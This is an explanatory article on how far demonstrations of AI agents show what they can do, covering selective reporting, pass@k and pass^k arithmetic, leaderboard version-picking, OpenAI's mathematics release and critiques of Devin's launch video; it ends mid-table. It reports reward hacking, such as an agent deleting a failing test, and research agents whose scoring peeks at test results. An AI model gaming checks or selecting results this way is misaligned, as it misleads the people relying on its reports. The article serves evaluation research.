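# How reliable are demonstrations of AI agents as evidence of what the agents can do?

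## What is a demonstration of an AI agent, and what can one success show?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Companies and researchers often demonstrate an agent by picking one or a few of its attempts and presenting them, in a video, launch post or written account, as evidence of what it can do. In January 2026, Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, described how hundreds of agents had spent a week writing a web browser. In February, Nicholas Carlini of the AI company Anthropic described how a team of agents had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) includes both in a survey of ten such projects from February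 2025 to March 2026. A demonstration is often the only public evidence of how agents perform on tasks this long, so it matters what a single success can show.

### One bug fix, from start to stop

Suppose a developer has a calendar program that wrongly accepts 29 February 2027 as a date. She types "fix the leap-year bug and make sure the tests pass" and starts an agent. The agent's model only produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. Other code runs the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it. That code, together with the standing instructions and the tools, is called the scaffold.

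The agent searches for the faulty function, changes a line and runs the tests. One fails, so the agent corrects its change, runs the tests again and reports that it has finished. This attempt, from start to stop, is a run. The trajectory (many people say "log" or "transcript") is the step-by-step record of the run. It contains the messages, the tool calls, what the tools returned and any visible reasoning. An artefact is anything the run uses or leaves behind that someone else could inspect. Here the artefacts are the prompt, the scaffold, the corrected file, the tests, the trajectory and the bill. If the developer restarts the agent after a crash, or hints that the fault is in a different file, that is an intervention.

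The same bug could become one task in a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule that testers run on many agents. SWE-bench, for example, consists of issues from real software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The testers would need an evaluation harness, the environment and scripts that give every agent a fresh copy of the program and apply the same tests to the result. Or the developer could record her screen, cut forty minutes down to ninety seconds and post the video. The agent's work might be identical in both cases, but with the video she has chosen which run the audience sees and how much of it.

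### Between a benchmark and a video

Some long projects fit neither description. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for a study of one or a few long, messy, real-world tasks, in which the evaluators judge the agent mainly by closely reading what it did. They place these studies at the far end of a gradient. Question-and-answer tests are at the start, followed by open-ended chat, agent benchmarks that record only the outcome, and agent benchmarks whose evaluators also read the logs. The two ends differ on five dimensions. The last column of the table below extends their scheme to demonstrations.

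| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation | Typical demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox, cut off from live users and services | Live users, services or platforms | Either |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human effort | Days or weeks of human effort | Anything from minutes to weeks |
| Number of tasks | A large suite | One or a few | One or a few, of the presenter's choosing |
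| Human intervention | Set-up only | Allowed for obstacles incidental to the ability under test | Often unstated |
| Method of evaluation | One aggregate score over many runs | In-depth reading of logs | The audience's impression of an excerpt or a finished product |

No single row is enough to classify an evaluation. Carlini's compiler project ran in a sandbox, but Kapoor and colleagues still count it because it was one long task with a qualitative assessment. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of economically valuable work, can be classified either way depending on how it is graded. OpenAI designed it for experts to grade each piece of work by hand, but people commonly quote results from a version graded by a language model.

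In the first three rows of the table, demonstrations differ little from open-world evaluations, and mostly in how they are documented. For example, Anthropic used agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser so that the holes could be fixed. Kapoor and colleagues would treat work like that as an evaluation only if someone had systematically and publicly documented the agent's role. By their count, almost every published open-world evaluation lacks at least one of four things: a clear definition of what it measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, and a joint account of cost and capability. Many of these studies are therefore closer to demonstrations than the name "evaluation" suggests.

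### Four claims in one video

Suppose the developer captions her video "Our agent fixes bugs on its own". A viewer could take this to mean that the agent fixed this bug once, that it usually fixes this bug, that it can fix other bugs of this kind, or that it fixed this one without human help. One real success shows only the first, and each of the other three needs different evidence.

**The agent did this once.** To check this claim, an outsider needs the program before and after the fix, to rerun the tests, and the trajectory, to see that the agent made the change and how. Passing tests are not quite enough, because the agent might have deleted the failing test or written a special rule that rejects only 29 February 2027. Getting a passing score without doing what the task was meant to test is called reward hacking. Kapoor and colleagues found it common in projects where agents ran fully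 autonomously.

A demonstration also has to be described precisely. Carlini's compiler passed 99% of the "torture tests" for GCC, a standard free compiler, and compiled the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Yet the code it produced was less efficient than the code GCC produces with every optimisation switched off. Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering compressed into days, while critics compared the result with what a competent compiler engineer would have built and were not impressed. Both could accept that the run had happened and that "an agent built a C compiler" was true if it meant a program that could compile Linux, but the phrase was too generous if it implied the quality of an expert's work.

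Showing that an agent usually succeeds at a task requires running the same agent on that task many times with the same settings and counting every attempt, including failures. An agent's results vary from run to run, sometimes by more than the difference between one agent and another. If the presenter chose which run to show, the agent might succeed nearly always or only rarely. Viewers also can't assume that reliability keeps up with general progress. In the essay version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues cite work by several members of their own group in which agents' average accuracy rose drastically while measures of reliability improved much more slowly.

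**It can do other tasks of this kind.** More runs on the leap-year bug will not support this claim. The presenter has to define the kind of task, such as fixing date errors or fixing any error in a small program, and then test the agent on examples that nobody used while building or adjusting it. Leap-year mistakes are well known, and corrected versions are easy to find. The answer may have been in the model's training data, and an agent with internet access may look it up during the run. Kapoor and colleagues concede that, for tasks that involve the internet, it is hard to tell whether an agent can do a class of tasks or has just retrieved one particular answer.

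Benchmarks are better evidence for this claim, because they contain many tasks and the presenter of an agent does not choose them. Their results can still mislead, because test questions leak into training data, and even when a test set stays secret, developers may train on very similar tasks.

**It did this without human help.** To check this claim, a viewer needs a record of when people intervened, why, and what they did. People also help before the run by writing the prompt and tests, building the scaffold, and perhaps doing several trial runs to check the set-up. The record should include this work too, so that viewers can judge how much it should reduce the credit given to the agent.

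In the survey, the human role ranges from only setting up the environment to collaborating with the AI. Kapoor and colleagues class it as "collaborative" in vinext, a project in which the internet company Cloudflare rebuilt most of the functions of Next.js, a popular framework for websites, in about a week and for about $1,100. Cloudflare's headline fairly credited both sides, since it was that "we" had rebuilt Next.js "with AI". Even careful reviewers find it hard to classify the human role consistently. In their text, Kapoor and colleagues describe both the compiler and an earlier project, in which Anthropic's Claude model played a Pokémon game, as tasks "with human intervention". In their table, the human role is "monitoring" for the compiler and "setup-only" for Pokémon.

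### An old complaint

Worries about impressive single results are much older than language models. In *We Need Better Standards for AI Research*, McCarthy (1984), then president of the field's American association, described the "Look, ma, no hands" syndrome, in which a paper reports only that a computer has done something no computer had done before. Such papers often used a single sample problem, and often did not state the class of problems the program was supposed to solve. Readers could suspect that the author had tuned the program to that one example and did not know whether it would work on another. This is the gap between the first claim and the third.

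McCarthy wanted journals to require a statement of a program's generality and, where the equipment allowed, to let referees try the program themselves. He also proposed a test for programs said to understand English. He would give the builders an alphabetical list of the words in a news story and in some questions about it. He would release the story and questions only after the builders had prepared their system and described its limitations. The test is well designed because builders can tune their system to the kind of task but not to the particular story and questions.

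Eight years earlier, McDermott (1976) had written in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* that the field was on the border of respectability and "therefore on the border of crackpottery". The essay is mainly about sloppy thinking. Paine (2009), in a blog post of the same title, summarises the three mistakes it ridicules. One is the belief that program modules would work together if only they could communicate in natural language. The other two are relevant to demonstrations.

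A "wishful mnemonic" is a name for a piece of code that describes what its author hopes it does. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces a passage in which McDermott advises a researcher who has called a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes it understands something. The same exercise works on present-day headlines. Lin's agents produced a program that could display simple websites but was far from production quality. If we call it G0034 and list what it does, the achievement is still considerable, but readers no longer assume that it does everything else the word "browser" suggests.

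McDermott's other criticism appears under the heading "Only a Preliminary Version of the Program was Actually Implemented". According to Paine, the section describes a researcher who identifies the faults of version I and then behaves as if version II already existed, which discourages anyone else from doing the work. A launch post that lists an agent's present failures as details for the next release can lead to the same mistake.

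An honest presenter can still mislead an audience by showing one good example. Neither McCarthy nor McDermott thought his colleagues dishonest. McCarthy saw no reason to suppose that people in AI were less motivated than other scientists to do good work, and McDermott expected that other fields would turn out to have "equally bad faults".

### What a best case is good for

Still, a single success is sometimes the right evidence. If someone claims that no agent can do a task, one genuine success refutes the claim, even if the agent succeeds only 2% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues base their defence of open-world evaluations on this point. Evaluators need large samples to measure average performance, but to find the upper limit of what agents can do, they need to see one agent working with ample resources and with people to remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. What agents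 can do today only under favourable conditions may soon be common, and learning of it early gives companies, institutions and governments time to prepare. Four weeks before publishing, the group therefore warned Apple that an agent had got a simple app into the App Store almost unaided.

Cost also strengthens the case for single demonstrations. Carlini's compiler took about $20,000 of computing, so repeating it a hundred times would cost about $2 million, too much for one task in a benchmark. In more affordable benchmarks, any task precise enough to grade automatically can also be trained for, and some platforms that host benchmarks are also training platforms. As a result, scores can overstate how useful an agent is. For example, project maintainers would reject many of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. Scores can also understate ability when an agent that could do the job fails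 because a website shows it a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) or limits how often it may send requests.

The weakest step in the argument is the forecast "may soon be common", which the run itself does not support, though some of the surveyed projects do. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop. In the second phase, the agent made a weekly profit and avoided failures seen in the first. But people could still talk it into giving away stock, so even in this case "can run a shop" needs a large qualification. How soon a capability spreads depends on its success rate and its price, and one run is weak evidence of either. Kapoor and colleagues say that when the probability of success is low, a single success may show that the task is feasible but little about a typical attempt. The costs reported in their survey ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands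 of dollars and were not clearly related to the task's difficulty.

They list other limitations of open-world evaluations. These evaluations cannot rank agents, because a few runs of each are not enough to tell a better agent from a luckier one. Other groups may be unable to reproduce a run, and an evaluation that uses the internet will have changed a year later because more answers are online. Experts must spend a lot of time judging the output. The logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so even a diligent reader with automated help will miss things.

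Kapoor and colleagues accept these drawbacks for the sake of realism, which seems reasonable when the question is whether an agent could do a task at all. But someone other than the presenter has to be able to check the success, and often nobody else can. One of the ten projects was a design tool that OpenAI's Codex agent built in about 25 hours for roughly $200. Kapoor and colleagues found no independent evaluation or live demonstration of it, only the account of the people who ran the project.

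## How much does showing only the best runs inflate performance?

Even when outsiders can confirm that an agent did what a demonstration shows, they often don't know how many other attempts the presenter made. Selective reporting means showing some runs, tasks or excerpts without saying how many others there were. It leaves out the denominator, the total number of attempts from which the reported successes came. This omission can make a weak agent look strong, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much it inflates performance.

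Take the developer with the calendar program again. Suppose her agent fixes the leap-year bug in a fraction p of its runs, and that one run has no influence on the next. A single run fails with probability 1 − p, so k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that she gets at least one success to film is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, the presenter has a 65% chance of at least one success in 10 tries and a 90% chance in 22. If it succeeds only 2% of the time, she needs 114 tries to reach 90%. On a small bug, that many tries take a night of computing. For a project like Carlini's compiler, at about $20,000 a run, even 22 tries would cost $440,000. An expensive demonstration is therefore less likely to be the best of many complete runs, although the presenter may have tried several cheaper projects before choosing that one.

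Demonstrations can also inflate performance when no team picks its best run. Suppose 20 teams each try a task once, with agents that succeed 10% of the time. There is an 88% chance that at least one team succeeds. Only the successful teams have something to show, and they can truthfully say that their agent did the task on its first try.

The formula has limits. If the agent cannot do the task at all, p is zero and more tries do not help. If the developer rewrites her prompt after each failure, the later runs have a better chance than the first, partly because of her work.

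### At least once, or every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is the formula above. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed, which is p^k for a single task. Which one matters depends on whether failed runs can be discarded. A programmer with good tests can let an agent try eight times and keep a version that passes, so pass@k is the relevant measure. Pass^k is more relevant to a shop whose agent handles refunds, because the agent gets one attempt per customer and every failure affects a customer.

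| Success rate in one run | At least one success in 8 runs (pass@8) | Success in all 8 runs (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 17% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 66% |

Someone who films the best of eight runs is in effect reporting pass@8, the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds. A viewer who concludes that the agent can be left alone with the job is assuming something closer to pass^8, the chance that all eight succeed. If each run independently has an 80% chance of success, pass@8 is almost 1 and pass^8 is 0.17.

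In practice nobody knows p, so testers run the agent n times on a task, count c successes and estimate both measures from those counts. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 5 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of those runs. Ten of them contain only successes, so pass^3, the chance that all three runs succeed, is 10/120, or 0.08. Another ten contain only failures, so pass@3, the chance that at least one run succeeds, is 110/120, or 0.92.

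Using the observed rate of 0.5 in place of p in the formulas gives 0.125 and 0.875. This shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k, as Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Because (1 − p)^k is a curve, the estimated probability that all k runs fail rises more when the observed rate is too low by chance than it falls when the rate is too high by the same amount. For the same reason, the shortcut overestimates pass^k.

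The second measure comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent plays a customer-service worker and a language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and a script checks whether the database ends up in the one correct state. On the 115 online shop tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded about 61% of the time on one try. Its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds at the same task eight times out of eight, was only about 25%.

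Those figures are two years old, but they still show how much an agent's reliability can vary from task to task. If the agent had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 2% of them. So it must have nearly always solved some tasks and rarely solved others. A presenter who knows which tasks are which can demonstrate a safe one live, in one take, without hiding any failed runs of that task.

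The evidence that reliability has lagged behind accuracy comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 26 τ-bench tasks with verified answers and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were. They used all these results to calculate a reliability score separate from accuracy.

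Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every run, even with the model's randomness setting at zero where the provider allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Newer agents may still be considerably more dependable in the everyday sense. The score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the agent's success rate, so an agent that always fails scores as well as one that always succeeds. If the success rate rises from 20% to 80%, the score is 0.36 at both rates, but pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts, rises from practically zero to 0.17. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and acknowledge that their choice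 of measures is partly subjective.

### What a chosen success is worth as evidence

Suppose a viewer of the developer's video thinks her agent is equally likely to be strong, succeeding in 90% of runs, or weak, succeeding in 20%. If she ran the agent once and it worked, that result is 4.5 times as likely with a strong agent as with a weak one (0.9 / 0.2), so his confidence that the agent is strong should rise from 50% to 82%.

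Now suppose she chose the video from ten tries and he never saw the others. A strong agent would almost certainly succeed at least once, but a weak one would too with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 0.89. The ratio falls to 1.12 to 1, so the same video that was fairly good evidence before is now almost none, and his confidence should rise only to 53%.

The full count would help him most, as the table shows. Each row gives one thing he might learn and how probable it is if the agent is strong and if it is weak.

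| What the viewer learns | If strong (90%) | If weak (20%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, and it succeeded | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 to 1 for strong |
| At least one of ten runs succeeded | almost 1 | 0.89 | 1.12 to 1 for strong |
| The first success came on the third try | 0.009 | 0.128 | 14 to 1 for weak |
| Exactly nine of ten runs succeeded | 0.39 | 0.000004 | about 95,000 to 1 for strong |
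| Exactly one of ten runs succeeded | 0.000000009 | 0.27 | about 30 million to 1 for weak |

The last two rows are compatible with the same video. If a developer whose agent succeeded nine times out of ten publishes only the best run, she leaves out most of her evidence, and viewers can't tell her agent from one that succeeded once.

A viewer can also ask how low the true success rate, p, could reasonably be, without choosing two particular rates to compare. The usual measure is a one-sided 95% lower bound, the rate at which a result this good would turn up only 5% of the time. For one success in one run, the bound is 5%, because the chance of success in a single run is p itself. Even an unselected success is therefore weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If the success was the best of ten runs, the bound is the solution of 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.05, which is about 0.5%, a tenth of the bound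 for a single run.

### What else a presenter can choose

A presenter can choose which task to show as well as which run. Choosing the task is harder to detect, because the agent may keep succeeding if someone repeats the chosen task.

Presenters also choose the wording of the prompt. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each instruction and found that some models were much more sensitive to the rewording than others. If a presenter tries five wordings and publishes the one that worked, users who write their own prompts should expect worse results.

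If a developer cuts a forty-minute run to a ninety-second excerpt, viewers see less than 4% of it, and the rest may include wrong turns or a hint from the developer.

The demonstrator can also inflate performance by choosing when to stop. If she keeps running the agent until it succeeds, she is certain to get a success eventually, as long as the chance of success on each run is above zero. She can also choose when to stop within one long run, by ending the recording when the program first works, before anyone tries a second feature.

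With three tasks, three prompts and three versions of the model, these choices multiply to 27 combinations. If each has an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one works is 94%. She could then publish the combination that worked and correctly say that she ran it only once.

The best-documented case of selection among model versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions before a release. Between January and March 2025, they counted 10 private models from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks, for a total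 of 43.

A score from a limited number of votes depends partly on luck. A company that tests several versions and publishes the one with the highest score tends to pick a version that was lucky as well as good. On average, the highest score is therefore above the expected score of any single version, even if all the versions are equally good. To check this on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

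LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that keeps the higher of two scores is taking advantage of that noise.

LMArena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report two different results from it, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. The gain in points therefore depends mainly on how widely the versions' scores are spread, and LMArena objected that the researchers had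 chosen that spread arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which faded to zero as new votes came in.

Both sides had a stake in the argument. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product. But the two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because new votes average out the luck in a selected score but not a real difference between versions. LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps a company find its best model.

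LMArena first replied on social media that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed, because a company could still test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest. LMArena later promised to mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release, if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Videos don't get a similar correction, because nobody adds new runs to them after they are published.

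### When the agent does the selecting

Some agents now run whole research projects and decide themselves which of their experiments to write up. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, make that decision.

Machine learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They train a program on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose between versions, and keep the third (the test set) for one final measurement. If they use the test set to choose between versions, the final score is too high, for the same reason that the best of 27 leaderboard scores is.

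Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects and picked five candidate experiments from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then made a copy of each set in which they reversed only the test results, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. They had each system's own scoring function choose a candidate, ten times per project. A function that ignored the test results would have chosen the same way from both sets.

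| Candidate chosen | Original results | Test results reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best in training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst in training and validation | 0% | 49% |

When the test results were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results about half the time. This happened because its designers had let the scoring function see the test results, not because anyone had told it to inflate its scores. The experiment does not measure how inflated the systems' published scores are, since candidates with such contradictory results would be unusual in practice. It also covers only two systems, both running on models from 2025 or earlier.

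The AI Scientist v2 was also selective about tasks. When Luo and colleagues offered it 20 datasets of varying difficulty, easy ones made up 18% of its choices. When they also listed the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones, that share rose to 47%. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it chose any.

A reader of the finished paper would have trouble noticing any of this. Luo and colleagues gave a language model 200 projects, half of which involved selection after the fact, and asked it to identify those. From the papers alone, it flagged 32% of them. With the logs and code as well, it flagged 67%. In both cases, it also wrongly flagged about a quarter of the other projects. So someone who publishes the only paper an agent produced may unknowingly be publishing the best of several hidden attempts.

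### 372 problems out of about 4,000

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. It said each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news of how many other problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on an unconfirmed, second-hand story that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. If that were true, and the failures had cost as much as the successes, the cost per solution would rise considerably, to about $100,000.

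A much larger release of 722 papers by an unreleased model followed on 6 October, announced in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. This time OpenAI also said how many problems it had given the model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), there were about 4,000, and OpenAI sorted the results into 372 groups, one for each problem on which the model had made progress. That is about 9% of the problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the 4,000.

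Leech and colleagues call the rate "insanely impressive", and it is for open research problems. They also note that it is well below the 45% OpenAI announced earlier. A success rate depends on the problems as much as on the model, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

For this reason it helps if someone other than the developer draws up the list. The research group Epoch AI has done so with a curated set of unsolved problems. Its *About FrontierMath* describes the set as something of a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics, because readers cannot tell from impressive individual results how common such results are among problems that matter.

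The figure of 372 out of 4,000 is also not quite the success rate of one fixed procedure. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI said that the most spectacular result did not come from its standard procedure. That result was a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more computing than the average of three hours per result.

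The figure of 4,000 allows a rough estimate of the failure rate, so the AI critic Gary Marcus overstated the problem when he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), the day after the release, that "we know nothing about the failure rate". His complaint that outsiders did not know the procedure is better supported, because OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

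None of this weakens a correct proof, because anyone competent can check its steps without knowing about the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A reader then only has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. For the result on the zeta function, that statement is nine lines long.

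Hidden failures can affect correctness in one way, through mistakes in checking. Suppose a model solves 300 problems and produces wrong proofs for another 3,700, and reviewers mistakenly accept 1% of the wrong proofs. They will publish 37 false results along with the 300 true ones, so 11% of what they publish will be false. If there had been only 100 wrong proofs, they would have published one false result. The more failures there are for each success, the more accurate the checking has to be, so computer-verified proofs are most valuable when failures greatly outnumber successes.

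OpenAI's release contained some mistakes, but not many for its size. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* that the company withdrew three papers within a day. Leech and colleagues report that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal in research mathematics.

The number of problems attempted matters much more to someone deciding whether to give the model a problem of their own. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each published result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If a failed attempt costs about the same, each advance costs nearly eleven times as much, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000. A mathematician with one particular problem has about a 90% chance of getting nothing, if that problem is typical of the 4,000.

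## What have videos and testimonials left out?

Viewers can use a count of attempts to see how often an agent fails, but they also need to know what happened in the attempt they are watching. Videos and testimonials about AI systems tend to leave out five things: whether the system did the advertised task or an easier one, whether waiting time or failed steps were cut, whether a person was controlling the system, how the inputs were prepared, and what knowledge the user supplied.

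None of these is always deceptive. Advertisers show products at their best, and viewers expect them to. A presentation becomes deceptive when the presenter knowingly misleads viewers about what happened. Outsiders can rarely find out what a presenter knew, but they can check what the presenter disclosed, where, and when.

### The Upwork job

In March 2024, the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, an agent with its own command line, code editor and browser. One launch video featured a job from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Cognition's chief executive, Wu (2024), wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that the company had tried giving Devin "real jobs on Upwork and it could do those too". Outlook Business' *Cognition AI Launches Devin, World's First AI Software Engineer* reports that Cognition also said Devin "has even completed real jobs on Upwork".

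The client in the video wanted to run existing computer vision models that detect road damage in photographs. In *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, 80 Level found large differences between his request and what Cognition had asked Devin to do.

| | The client's request | Cognition's demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The full job post | The first sentence of the post, and an order to "figure it out" |
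| Product | "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS" (a server rented from Amazon) | Working code, sample results and a report |
| Payment | An estimate of the price | No sign that the client hired or paid anyone |

Cognition left the client's request for instructions out of the prompt, so Devin could not have delivered what the client wanted. Devin might have written good instructions if asked, but the video doesn't show whether it could.

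In April 2024, the software engineer Carl Brown critiqued the video on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. He pointed out that the repository (the public folder holding the models and their code) already contained instructions for running the models. The instructions were old but worked after a one-line change. Devin did not seem to have used them. It wrote new code instead, and its long plan of ticked boxes made the job look more complicated than it was.

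Brown also looked at a scene in which Devin finds and fixes an error. The faulty file was not in the client's repository, so Devin had probably written it earlier in the same run. Correcting its own mistakes is useful, and most long tasks require it. But a viewer would naturally think Devin had found a fault in somebody else's software, which is harder because the agent first has to understand code it did not write.

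The editing made the work look quick, but the times next to the chat messages show that it took many hours and ran into the next day. Brown took about 30 minutes to do what the client had asked for. The comparison is a little unfair to Devin, since an agent that works unattended overnight can be useful even if it is slow. Calling the job trivial is also unfair to the client. He posted a video of his own, and according to 80 Level, he had been unable to get the different versions of the software to work together himself.

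In *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, Tangermann quotes Brown as calling what Devin did "kind of impressive". But Brown called the company's promise that viewers could watch Devin get paid for doing work "just a lie".

Brown was right that the promise was false. The other faults are harder to classify. Picking a suitable job is ordinary promotion, and so is speeding up a recording, as long as the presenter doesn't make a claim about speed. Cognition also left a good deal of evidence public, since Brown worked from the video, the job post and the code repository. Wu's caption under the video was accurate. It said that Devin wrote and debugged code to run a computer vision model, then sampled the data and compiled a report. The sentence above the caption was misleading because it presented this work as a completed freelance job.

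Neither 80 Level nor Tangermann, who wrote nine months after Brown's video, reports any reply from Cognition to Brown's criticisms. The company could have answered most of them by publishing a record of the run. Cognition later wrote in *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* that every Devin session has a full execution trace, with the user's request, every action and the resulting code. If the company had such a trace in March 2024, it could have shown which files Devin wrote and how long each step took.

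The launch post did include one piece of much better evidence, Cognition's test of Devin on a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in the sample without help, a big advance on the previous best unassisted result of 1.96%. But it still failed on about six issues out of seven, which viewers could not have learned from the Upwork video.

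### A month of ordinary work

Cognition at first gave only a few users access to Devin, so for most of 2024 outsiders had little evidence about it beyond enthusiastic posts and the company's videos. Devin became generally available in December. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025), by three members of the research lab Answer.AI, then reported how it did on 20 tasks from their own work. The report listed every task with its result, including the failures.

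| Kind of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Change an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **14** | **3** |

Devin succeeded at its first two tasks of the month. The first was to copy data from Notion, a note-taking program, into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read the documentation for both services and guided the user through Google's settings. The work took about an hour, with only a few minutes of human effort. Another team member then used his phone to have Devin build a program that tracked the positions of Jupiter and Saturn. If the team had written a post at that point, they could truthfully have reported that Devin had completed every task, but it succeeded at only one of the next 18.

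Some of the failures would have looked fine in a short video. When Husain and colleagues asked for a simple colour theme for a website, Devin produced a page with attractive buttons. When they tried to change the theme, they found that it did nothing and that the colours came from the default settings. Other failures used up human time. One team member spent several hours trying to get Devin to add a check for conflicting data, gave up, and wrote the feature himself in about 90 minutes. Devin also spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way the hosting service did not support.

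Their grading was not especially harsh. They counted the research task as a success even though some of the code was wrong, because they only wanted a general idea of how to build the program. They also marked the impossible hosting task as inconclusive.

Their sample does have weaknesses. They chose tasks that came up in their own work, and several depended on nbdev, a programming tool that Answer.AI relies on but few other companies use. Devin handled nbdev badly despite having the documentation, so a team with more conventional tools might have had better results. Twenty tasks are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they had been a random sample, 3 successes in 20 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

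A smaller test gave a similar result. In the blog post *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI described giving the agent ten tasks on a chat application, at a total cost of $212. Devin fully completed one task, the simplest of the ten, and partly completed another.

These rates, 15% and 10%, are close to the 13.86% that Cognition had measured on SWE-bench. The tasks were so different that the match may be luck. Still, a customer who relied on the benchmark score would have been much less surprised than one who relied on the video.

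### Devin since then

Devin has changed since the launch video and the Answer.AI test. Researchers later measured how often software projects accept its pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, which the people in charge can merge (accept) or close.

| Source | Devin's pull requests in the sample | Period | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinna and colleagues | 2,252, in projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub | December 2024 to July 2025 | 61.6% |
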